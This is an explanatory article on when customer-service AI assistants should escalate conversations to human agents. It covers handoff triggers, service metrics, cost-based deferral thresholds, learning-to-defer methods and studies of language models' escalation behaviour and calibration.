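# When a customer service assistant should hand a conversation to a human

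## What is a handoff, and what else can an assistant do?

Many companies now use an AI system, the assistant, as the first contact for customers who have a question or a problem with an order, a bill or an account. The assistant communicates by text or voice, works out what the customer wants and tries to settle the matter. In a handoff, the assistant passes a live conversation, and responsibility for its outcome, to a human agent, who is an employee or contractor who talks to customers. A handoff is often called an "escalation" in the industry.

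A handoff rule determines, at every turn, whether the assistant continues the conversation or hands it to a human. The rule may be a line of code, an instruction in plain English, or a trained model that estimates how the conversation will end.

The rule matters more as assistants gain the power to change things. Many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, as the research firm Gartner (2026) observed in July, but the software on sale can do much more. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes assistants in its service-centre system that look up orders, process refunds and update customer records with no human involved. Amazon expanded these abilities on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). In Salesforce's *State of Service*, a survey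 by a company that sells such systems, 66% of service organisations report using AI that takes actions, up from 39% in spring 2025. Because that figure counts organisations, it doesn't show how many conversations these systems handle, or how well. *Learning on the Job* (2026) put the best published results in July on one hard test of banking service at about 25% of tasks completed, though newer models may already have done better.

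### The options at a difficult turn

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that it charged her card twice for one pair of shoes, 60 dollars each time. The assistant finds one order and two payments. One payment has gone through, and the other is marked "pending". The pending payment could be a temporary hold that will expire on its own in a few days, or a real second charge that hasn't gone through yet. The customer insists that the money has already left her account.

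The assistant can do six things at this point: answer, act, ask, decline, consult a human in the background, or hand over.

The assistant could answer that pending payments often disappear and suggest that she wait, which is good advice if the payment is a hold and poor advice otherwise. It could act by refunding 60 dollars at once. She would be pleased, but the shop would lose 60 dollars if the payment was only a hold. Or it could ask whether her bank's app lists the second payment as pending or completed, which would take one more message and might show whether the payment is a hold.

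Questions try customers' patience, though, so companies limit them. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working customer service system in which a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text, chooses among three moves: answer, clarify or hand over. Ordinary program code counts the clarifying questions and stops them at a limit, even if the model chooses to ask another.

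The assistant can also decline without handing the conversation over. For example, it may say that it cannot deal with disputed payments and perhaps give a telephone number. Researchers call it abstention whenever a system declines to answer or act, whether or not someone else takes over. Whether someone does makes a large difference to the customer, because after a bare refusal she has to start again somewhere else.

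In consulting, the least familiar of the six options, the assistant stays in the conversation and puts a question to an employee whom the customer never meets. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard form for such a question, called a whisper. A whisper is a narrow question, such as whether to refund or replace an item, with a deadline and a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. The proposal is a public draft suited to pilots, and is not yet an established practice. Here the assistant might ask the billing team whether the second payment is a hold. If the team can't tell either, or the customer has had enough, the assistant can still hand the conversation over.

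Small additions can make the same conversation much harder. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) traces difficulty to goals that depend on each other, fallback instructions, confirmations the customer must give, and actions that change records. Her message would involve all four if she wrote, "Refund me today, or else cancel my other order, but only if I keep the discount, and check with me first."

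### What sets off a handoff

The clearest reason for a handoff is that the customer asks for one. Amazon Connect lets either the customer or the assistant start a handoff, its vice-president Pasquale DeMaio told the trade publication CX Dive.

Other handoffs follow a fixed rule, such as handing over when the customer has made the same request three times. Applying such a rule still takes judgment, because something has to decide whether "you billed me twice" and "where is my 60 dollars?" are the same request. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested how well language models can check compliance with this rule, using 286 conversations that included deliberately hard examples. The assistant had followed the rule in 147 of them, failed to hand over after three repetitions in 69, and handed over too soon in 70. Three inexpensive models, given the policy in plain words, classified between 56%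 and 69% of the conversations correctly, where a coin toss would get about half. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 95% when Mazza and Levi split the policy into small questions for the models and left the counting to program code.

A handoff can also rest on a prediction that the assistant is failing or soon will. For *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), experts reviewed 7,500 conversations between shoppers and a chatbot on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and marked each message at which a human should step in. They looked for requests for a person, unsatisfactory answers, negative emotion, and repetition by either side. About 93% of the conversations contained at least one marked message. The warning signs remain more relevant than that percentage, which reflects the chatbots of 2020.

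The remaining trigger is high stakes, which can justify a handoff even when the assistant is probably right. Sometimes the decision exceeds the assistant's authority. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an AI system proposes a customer credit above a set limit, so the case goes to a human reviewer. The stakes can also depend on the customer's circumstances. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built at the British bank NatWest. It questions people who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and then routes them to the right team. A separate component checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable and moves that customer to another channel, such as a direct line to specialists. A double charge of 60 dollars would not normally count as high stakes, but it might if the customer mentioned that this was her food money for the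 week.

### After the decision

Once the assistant starts a handoff, the conversation joins a queue. The wait may last seconds if a suitable human agent is free, and much longer at busy times. At night there may be nobody available, and the assistant can then only arrange a callback. Some customers leave before anyone answers, so counting the handoffs an assistant starts will overstate the number completed.

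The human agent should receive the conversation history, as in a warm transfer, so that the customer doesn't have to repeat herself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building AI systems that act, lists the minimum a handoff should contain: the original request word for word, what the system has done and what it tried without success, the reason for the handoff and the evidence for it, enough of the current state to resume from the same point, and a suggested next step, clearly labelled as a suggestion. If the assistant has already started a refund and the note leaves that out, the human agent may send a second one.

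The human agent then reads the note, replies, and takes over the decision. In the example, the agent checks with the payment company, learns that the second charge was real, and refunds it. The last step is closure, when someone marks the case as solved. The customer's problem may last several days longer, until the refund reaches her card.

### Two errors, and the matter of timing

A needless handoff passes on a conversation that the assistant would have resolved well. In a missed handoff, the assistant keeps a conversation although a human would have served the customer better. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a system that does not escalate when it is wrong spreads its errors at scale, while one that always escalates saves nobody any work. How a company should balance the two depends on how serious each error is.

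Neither error is easy to see in a service centre's records, because they don't show how a conversation would have gone if the assistant had made the other choice. Researchers therefore tend to use test conversations in which they have decided beforehand whether a handoff is right. Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% for NatWest's handoffs. Needless handoffs lower precision, which is the share of handoffs that were warranted, and missed handoffs lower recall, which is the share of warranted handoffs that the system made. However, the tests relied on a set of trigger phrases, and a frightened customer may not use any of them.

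People can also disagree about which handoffs are needless. *XYEval* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to misguided requests, includes a simulated airline passenger who angrily demands compensation for a completed flight, or a supervisor. The assistant had access to the airline's policy but transferred the passenger anyway. *XYEval* treats this as giving in and counts the transfer as unhelpful. That judgment is fair about the compensation if a supervisor could only repeat the policy. But the passenger had asked for a person, and many companies would consider that enough reason to transfer them.

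Even a warranted handoff can come at the wrong moment. If the assistant hands over the double charge after the first message, the human agent has to look up the order and ask about the pending payment, which the assistant could have done. If it waits until the customer has explained herself four times, the human agent has to deal with an angry customer. Liu and colleagues score handoffs on their timing. When early and late handoffs are penalized equally, a handoff that comes *d* messages too early or too late scores exp(−*d*²/2*T*²), where *T* is the tolerance, set at 1, 2 or 3 messages. A handoff that is one message off scores 0.61 at the strictest setting and 0.95 at the loosest, whereas a standard accuracy score such as F1 would give it nothing. Another setting penalizes late handoffs more than early ones, or the reverse, depending on whether impatient customers or a shortage of staff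 is the bigger problem for the company.

### What service centres measure

Since companies cannot count the two errors directly, they watch other numbers. Five are common.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent | Customers who gave up count the same as customers whose problem the assistant solved |
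| Repeat-contact rate | Share of customers who return with the same problem within a set time, such as seven days | Customers who return later, complain elsewhere or take their business away |
| Customer rating | Score that customers give in a short survey afterwards | The views of everyone who skips the survey; anger at a policy looks like anger at the service |
| Handling time | Time a human agent spends on a conversation, including notes | The mix of cases: the average rises when the assistant takes the easy ones, even if human agents work as well as before |
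| Waiting time | Time from the start of a handoff to the human agent's first reply | Very long waits behind a good average, and the time already lost with the assistant |

A bad ending can look good on all five measures. Suppose the assistant tells the customer three times that pending payments usually disappear, and she closes the chat. Containment goes up, and she has used no human agent's time and has not waited in a queue. She ignores the survey. Nine days later the second charge is still on her statement and she writes again, but a seven-day count of repeat contacts misses her. Companies that look at repeat contacts alongside containment will catch some of these cases. Rewarding containment alone gives a company's staff a reason to make human agents hard to reach.

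Checking whether the assistant achieved the right result is a better test, but it also misses something, which is whether the assistant followed the rules. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, through 120 simulated service tasks in banking, insurance, health care and three other regulated fields. The company's records showed the right result at the end of 69% of the 840 runs. The assistant both achieved the right result and took the steps the rules required in only 14% of all runs. For banking, the figures were 94% and 6%.

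The size of that gap is uncertain because another language model did much of the grading, and it agreed with a human expert on 88% of the conversations used to develop it. But of the 466 runs that reached the right result by a faulty route, 137 failed fixed checks, such as whether the steps were in the right order, which don't depend on a model's judgement. Yu and colleagues' banking tasks include a required step for when a bank wants a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing. The bank must tell her this and give her the address. A customer who reported a double charge to such a bank could have her dispute filed correctly but never be told that she still had to send a letter.

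## When is a handoff worth its cost?

If a company can estimate what needless and missed handoffs cost, it can calculate how likely the assistant must be to get a case right to justify continuing without a human.

### The basic threshold

The calculation in *Act or Escalate?* uses two prices. The handling cost, *c_l*, pays for the human agent's time. The error cost, *c_w*, is the damage that a wrong answer or action does. If the assistant has a chance *p* of being right, carrying on costs (1 − *p*) × *c_w* on average. Handing over costs *c_l*, whatever *p* is. The handoff is therefore cheaper when

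*c_l* < (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*.

For the double charge on the shoes, suppose a human agent's time costs 6 dollars and a mistake costs 60. The threshold is then 1 − 6/60 = 0.90. If the assistant is 80% likely to be right, continuing costs the shop 12 dollars on average, so the assistant should hand over the conversation. If it is 95% likely to be right, the expected loss is only 3 dollars, so it should continue.

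Any other threshold costs more. At 0.95, the shop would pay 6 dollars for each extra handoff to avoid an expected loss of 3 to 6 dollars. At 0.80, it would save 6 dollars on each handoff it skipped but accept an expected loss of 6 to 12 dollars.

A misjudged *p* has the same effect as a badly chosen threshold. If the shop sets the threshold at 0.90, an assistant that overrates its chances by five percentage points will hand over only when its real chance is below 0.85. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost grows with the size of this bias, whether the assistant is too confident or too cautious. Language models often misjudge their chances by more than five points.

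### When the human can be wrong too

The calculation so far assumes that human agents make no mistakes. If they get 5% of these cases wrong, at 60 dollars per mistake, a handoff costs 6 dollars in time plus an average of 3 dollars in mistakes, or 9 dollars in total. The threshold then falls to 1 − 9/60 = 0.85.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the general formula for when an AI model should pass its work to a stronger model, and the formula applies equally to handing over to a human. If *q* is the chance that whoever takes over will be right, the assistant should hand over when *p* < *q* − *c_l*/*c_w*. In the example, that threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

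| Chance that the assistant is right | Cost of carrying on | Cost of a handoff if the human is never wrong | Cost of a handoff if the human is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $12.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| 88% | $7.20 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| 95% | $3.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 |

At 88%, the right decision depends entirely on how good the human agent is.

Human agents are also better at some questions than others, so an assistant's uncertainty is not always a good reason to hand over. Suppose the assistant has a 70% chance of being right about whether the second charge is real. A human agent can check with the payment company and will be right 98% of the time, so the handoff costs 7.20 dollars, against 18 for carrying on. Now suppose the customer asks whether her bank will release a hold before Friday. Nobody at the shop can find out, so the assistant and a human agent each have a 70% chance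 of being right. The customer would wait in a queue for an answer that is no more reliable, and the handoff would cost 24 dollars, against 18 for carrying on.

According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the best rule for deferral in general compares the model's expected loss with the human's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The model's uncertainty is still a useful signal when a company knows little about its human agents. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), sending humans the cases on which an algorithm was least certain worked better than leaving every case to the algorithm or every case to humans. Sorting the cases by the predicted difference between human and algorithmic error worked better still.

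### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

C. K. Chow worked on the basic threshold in 1957 for machines that recognise characters, and gave a general treatment in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's machine could reject a character instead of guessing what it was. In modern notation, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, and the machine should reject whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. For the shop, *c* is 6/60, which gives 0.90 again. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the rejection cost can vary from case to case, so a shop could use a higher *c* at night.

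To apply the rule, an assistant needs accurate probability estimates only near its threshold for handing off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with *c* = 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines to answer. It therefore answers yes whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

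Chow's 1970 paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds. In principle, a company could estimate its assistant's errors by counting handoffs, without checking the answers. But this works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. A shop whose assistant is overconfident about refunds but not about delivery dates could set a higher threshold for refunds.

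Chow's rule sets a penalty for rejecting a case, regardless of who handles it afterwards. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how later researchers addressed this. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri trained a predictor and its rejection rule together. In 2018 Madras and colleagues included the human's decisions when calculating the penalty, an approach they called learning to defer.

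### How a model learns to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into a classifier *h*, which chooses an answer, and a rejector *r*, which equals 1 when the human decides and 0 when the classifier does. For a case *x* with right answer *y* and human answer *m*, the combined loss is

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E( (1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*} ).

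E is the average over all cases, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases the system keeps and the human's mistakes on the cases it passes on.

To make this loss as small as possible, the classifier should choose the most probable answer, and the rejector should defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as that answer is:

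P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*).

This version assigns no cost to the human's time. Adding a cost for each deferral restores the earlier rule, in which the human has to be better by at least *c_l*/*c_w*.

A neural network cannot easily learn from this loss, because it learns through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. Researchers therefore train with a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that responds to every adjustment. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives each option *k* a score *g*(*k*) and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

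*s*(*k*) = exp(*g*(*k*)) / Σ exp(*g*(*j*)), where the sum covers every answer and "defer".

The surrogate loss for one case is then

−log *s*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *s*(defer).

Because −log *s* shrinks as the share *s* grows, training raises the share of the right answer. It also raises the share of "defer", but only on cases the human got right. The trained system picks the option with the largest share.

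Mozannar and Sontag prove that this surrogate is consistent, meaning that the model with the lowest surrogate loss makes the same decisions as the model with the lowest combined loss, provided the model can represent any rule and has unlimited data. They show that when the surrogate loss is at its minimum, each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + *q*, where *q* is the human's chance of being right, and the share of "defer" is *q* divided by 1 + *q*. Since the divisor is always the same, the option most likely to be right has the largest share.

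For example, suppose the second charge is real with probability 0.70 and a hold with probability 0.30, and a human agent would be right with probability 0.95. The shares are 0.36 for "real", 0.15 for "hold" and 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers. If the human agent would be right with probability 0.60 instead, the share for "real" is 0.44 and the share for "defer" is 0.38, so the system answers "real".

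A simpler method trains one model to answer and a separate model to predict whether the human will be right, then compares their confidence. This method is also consistent, so joint training can only help when data or model size is limited, by letting the classifier concentrate on the cases the human will not handle. With 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's jointly trained system classified 70% of test images correctly, compared with 62% for the separate models. On a larger set of tweets, which the systems sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, the two methods performed about equally well. A company that builds on a large pretrained model may therefore gain little from joint training.

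Adding a fair human to a system does not necessarily make the system fairer, and the average number of mistakes does not show this problem. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other tweets. For the simulated human, the gap was only 3 points. But when the separate-models method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 45 points.

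### When data on human decisions are scarce

For each case, training requires the conversation up to the possible handoff, the correct outcome, and what a human agent decided. Ordinary service centre records rarely contain all three. There is no human decision for conversations the assistant kept, and perhaps nobody checked the results of those a human agent took.

One remedy is to predict the missing human answers. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the human would err, and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for separate models, but it deferred 48% of the images, while the separate models deferred 21%. At the shop's prices of $6 for a deferral and $60 for a mistake, it would have cost $5.13 per case, compared with $4.18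 for the separate models. Neither system was given those prices, but the comparison shows that a gain in accuracy can cost more than it saves.

The data problem grows when there are many human agents with different strengths. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained a single model to build a profile from a few of an expert's past decisions and predict where that expert will be right. As few as 20 labelled decisions per expert were enough to generate the missing training data. However, the ten experts were simulated, and each was always right on eight of ten kinds of picture and always wrong on the other two. Real agents' strengths are much less clear-cut, so a service centre would probably need more examples.

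Other methods reduce the need for training data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) summarises a method by Nguyen and colleagues that alternates between estimating the missing human answers and refitting the model, and can also limit each person's workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that learns, while in use, which of several groups of people to consult about which pictures.

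When an assistant learns while in use, its mistakes can go unnoticed, because the company finds out whether it was right only when a human checks. If the assistant gets a few billing questions right by luck, it stops handing them over, and nobody sees its later mistakes. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the assistant's accuracy, which rises as evidence accumulates. With 50,000 conversations planned, their formula gives an estimate of 0.27 after ten correct answers out of ten. An assistant with a threshold of 0.90 would need 126 correct answers in a row before it could keep such questions. That seems slow for questions about delivery times, but reasonable for refunds.

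Human reliability also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading breast scans correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If a tired human agent's error rate rose from 5% to 15%, handing off the double charge would cost 15 dollars and the threshold would fall to 0.75. Mou and colleagues let the rejector use the time and the person's recent results. In tests with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real image annotators, this raised the system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Most of the gain came from learning how accuracy usually changes over a session, and little came from tracking each person's latest results. A service centre could therefore get much of the benefit without minute-by-minute scoring of its employees, which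 Mou and colleagues warn could become surveillance.

Even an unreliable employee may be worth asking when the assistant only consults them in the background. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that always forecasts too high. A system that has learned the size of the bias can subtract it. Similarly, if an employee's estimates of refund times are always two days too short, the assistant can add two days before replying.

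### One more try

A conversation gives the assistant the choice again at every turn. Waiting costs time and patience, but it can also bring information.

Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of being right about the double charge. Answering now costs 12 dollars on average and handing over costs 9. The assistant could also first ask the customer what her bank's app shows, which costs 1 dollar in time and patience. Say there is a 60% chance that her reply raises the assistant's chance of being right to 95%, and a 40% chance that it lowers it to 57.5%. In the first case the assistant answers, at an expected cost of 3 dollars. In the second it hands over for 9. The expected cost of asking first is 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.40 dollars, which is less than the cost of answering or handing over immediately.

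The average chance of being right is still 80% after the question, since 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 57.5% = 80%. The benefit comes from being able to act differently depending on the reply. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which has value even if nobody expects the share price to rise.

The general method is to work backwards from the last turn. There the assistant picks the cheaper of answering and handing over. At every earlier turn it compares

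the cost of handing over now

with

the cost of one more turn + the expected cost of the best choice afterwards.

The assistant's failed attempts can make a later handoff harder for the human agent. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, human agents were much less able to restore service quality once a customer's frustration had built up. The agent may also have to undo something the assistant did, such as cancelling the wrong order.

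Suppose handing over now costs 9 dollars. Another try costs 1 dollar and has a 40% chance of solving the problem, but if it fails, a handoff will cost 12 dollars. The expected cost of trying is 1 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.20 dollars, so the assistant should try. If that fails, a second try would cost another dollar and have a 20% chance of success, and a handoff after a second failure would cost 15 dollars. The expected cost of the second try is 1 + 0.8 × 15 = 13 dollars, more than the 12 dollars for a handoff, so the assistant should hand over after one failed try.

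The result depends heavily on the assistant's estimate of its chances of success. The first try is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. At 30%, it would cost $9.40, and the assistant should hand the conversation over immediately.

A rule based only on the present turn misses these effects. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) compares deferring to a doctor now with deferring one step later, including any further deferrals that may follow. The system defers when waiting is sufficiently likely to make the patient worse off, even after counting the cost of the doctor's time, so it defers before the harm occurs. In this model, the doctor takes over for one step at a time and the system can then resume, whereas a customer who has reached a human agent usually stays with that person.

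A real conversation can develop in too many ways for anyone to list them all and work backwards. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, avoided this problem in studying a related decision, when a salesperson should give up on a call. They worked out in hindsight the best time to stop each of 11,627 calls from a European telecommunications firm, then trained a language model to make the same choice from the transcript so far. On calls not used to train the model, stopping at 60 or 90 seconds whenever the model's output was to quit would have cut total call time by 36% and kept 130 of 132 sales.

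Handoffs are harder to learn this way. When a salesperson stays on the line, the recording shows what happened, and quitting means no sale. But when an assistant keeps a conversation, the records don't show what a handoff would have achieved. A company could find out by handing over a random sample of conversations at different turns. The theory of looking ahead also needs more testing. Shaikh's experiment with two coding models used the same threshold throughout, so it does not show how much the backward calculation adds.

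### What the calculation leaves out

The shop's 60-dollar error cost is the least certain number in the example. A mistake may cost less if the customer writes again and a human agent corrects it, and much more if she never returns. With an error cost of 30 dollars the threshold would be 0.75, and with 120 dollars it would be 0.90. *Act or Escalate?* describes its use of fixed, known costs as a simplification.

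The threshold also depends on whose costs the company counts. The shop bears the loss from a mistaken refund, but if the assistant tells the customer to wait when the charge was real, she is left 60 dollars short. If the shop valued this second mistake at 20 dollars, for the complaint it might cause, the threshold would be 0.65, and the assistant could keep cases in which it had a one-in-three chance of being wrong about her money.

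The formula also assumes that each case is independent. Suppose that a single fault leads 100 customers to report double charges on the same morning, and that the assistant has one explanation for all of them, with an 88% chance of being right. That is above the threshold of 0.85, so the assistant would keep all 100 cases, at an expected cost of 720 dollars. If it instead handed over one case and applied the human agent's finding to the rest, the expected cost would be 306 dollars, made up of 6 for the agent's time and 300 for the 5% chance that the agent is wrong. A sudden run of similar complaints is a reason to hand one over, even if the assistant's confidence is above the threshold.

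Learning to defer needs a right answer to compare decisions with, and customer service does not always have one. Two experienced human agents may disagree about whether a late parcel deserves a $10 credit, and both may be within the policy. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, describe the same problem in moderating online forums, where the guidelines are vague and change often. *Act or Escalate?* treats the recorded human decision as correct. This makes testing easier, but it means that the human can never be counted as wrong, and the difference between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.85 disappears. A company could instead have several people judge a sample of cases and use only the ones they agree on, but this would leave out many of the cases where handoffs matter most.

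Finally, the calculation assumes that a human agent is available. If the customer has to wait, and the wait costs 3 dollars in lost goodwill, the handoff costs 12 dollars instead of 9 and the threshold falls to 0.80. The handoff also delays everyone behind that customer in the queue, so Saketos and colleagues include that delay in the cost of each handoff and recalculate the threshold as the queue changes.

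## Can a language model tell when it should hand over?

To apply a threshold, an assistant needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Before language models could evaluate their own answers, researchers trained separate programs to detect conversations that were going wrong.

### Detectors trained on labelled conversations

In 2020, Liu and colleagues collected two sets of Taobao conversations, 3,500 about clothing and 4,000 about makeup. Experts labelled about 19% of the messages "transferable" and the rest "normal." The researchers then trained a neural network to assign the same labels from the conversation so far.

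The network used an estimate of how hard each message was to read, based on its length, grammar and rare words. It also used a score for emotion and compared each message with earlier ones, because repetition suggests that the chatbot is stuck. The network's F1, a combination of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was 67% for clothing and 69% for makeup. The best of nine competing methods reached 62% on both. On the score that allows handoffs to be a message or so early or late, the network reached 73% for clothing and 72% for makeup at the strictest setting, and 86% and 84% at the loosest.

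The forgiving score also has a weakness. It averages over the messages that the network flags, so a network that flags only the last of three transferable messages gets a perfect score, even though the customer would already have received two bad answers.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, trained one network to predict both which messages were transferable and the customer's final rating. The data were 10,000 conversations about clothes and 3,540 about makeup, in which only 7% of messages were transferable. The network's F1 for transferable messages was 69% on clothes and 66% on makeup, compared with 67% and 61% for the 2020 network on the same data. Knowing how satisfied a customer is evidently helps to predict a handoff, and vice versa.

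Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, accounted for labour cost by penalizing the network during training for the handoffs it predicted. Needless handoffs fell from 59.0% to 53.4% of all errors on the 2020 clothing data, and from 56.6% to 54.2% on the makeup data. F1 rose by less than half a point. Since accuracy barely changed, the network seems mostly to have made fewer needless handoffs by missing more necessary ones, which helps a company only if missed handoffs cost it less than needless ones.

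### One model that answers and decides

These detectors needed thousands of labelled messages and ran separately from the chatbot. A language model can follow a handoff rule written in plain English without any labelled examples. A company can therefore let the model that answers customers also decide when to hand over, but it then loses the independent check that a separate detector provides.

Qiscus' *AI Escalation Management*, an article from a company that sells customer service software, compares two ways of building a customer service assistant. In the simpler design, one model either searches the help pages or hands over. It should hand over if the customer asks for a person, if the help pages don't cover the question, or if its confidence is too low. The other design divides the work among specialised components, including one that sorts incoming messages and others that deal with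 common questions, complaints and handoffs. The test data came from 100 real conversations, according to Qiscus' *Single vs Multi Agent AI for CS*.

Human annotators judged 3,612 of the 4,265 messages transferable. When one model did all the work, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 29% of these and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 64%. Gemini rarely flagged messages that the assistant could have handled (8%), but this rose to 54% when Qiscus divided the work among components that still used Gemini.

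Qiscus also measured how well each system ranked transferable messages above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single-model version scored 0.70 and the best divided version 0.69, so the designs may differ more in how readily they hand over than in how well they identify the messages that call for it. If so, a company could correct much of the bias by moving the threshold, though neither design would then be good at telling the messages apart.

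Qiscus tested only two models, both old by late 2026, on one company's data. It also counted messages rather than customers. An assistant that hands over at the tenth message gets no credit for the nine before it, so a recall of 29% doesn't mean that 71% of customers never reached a person. The annotators who called 85% of messages transferable either applied a much broader standard than Taobao's experts did or read much worse conversations.

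### Acting or escalating on a single decision

*Act or Escalate?*, published by Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju in April 2026, isolates the decision to hand over. The researchers gave eight language models real cases with a recorded human choice: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first predicted the choice. The researchers then showed it that prediction again and had it choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate to a human.

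Most cases came with an accuracy signal, a sentence about how well a simple rule had predicted similar cases. For a loan, the signal might be that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Because the signal set the model's expected accuracy, the researchers could see how much risk it would take.

They summarised this as an implicit threshold, the accuracy at which a model escalates half of its cases. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, so both often acted on predictions little better than a coin toss. It was 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, because the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results, and for these two the line was still above 50% escalation at perfect accuracy.

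Nobody had told the models how serious an error would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that changes models may change its handoff rule without meaning to. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same developer, have thresholds 38 points apart. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without the signal as it had with a signal of 85%, they took its estimate to be 85%. This assumes that the model's threshold for escalating stayed the same. The inferred estimate exceeded actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

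A good average can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the real figure of 78%. But the estimates were 38 points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of comments. A shop that checked only the average would not notice if its assistant handed over simple delivery questions and kept difficult refunds.

Next, the researchers told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the best threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason for longer before choosing. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the better choice by that measure.

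| What the model was given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither stating the costs nor allowing more reasoning helped much alone. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. It used the stated costs well only when it could reason through them. The reasoning tests used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

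Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, did better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the signal, calculate the error rate, and multiply it by the cost ratio. For example, with an accuracy of 80% and a ratio of 4, the expected cost of acting is 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 escalations. This is less than the cost of one escalation, so the model should act. The trained model chose correctly in about 100% of cases at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings, which were left out of its training.

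Without the signal, the figure fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates how well this works. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any accuracy in that range leads to an escalation, which is nearly always the right choice. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the exact accuracy matters, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

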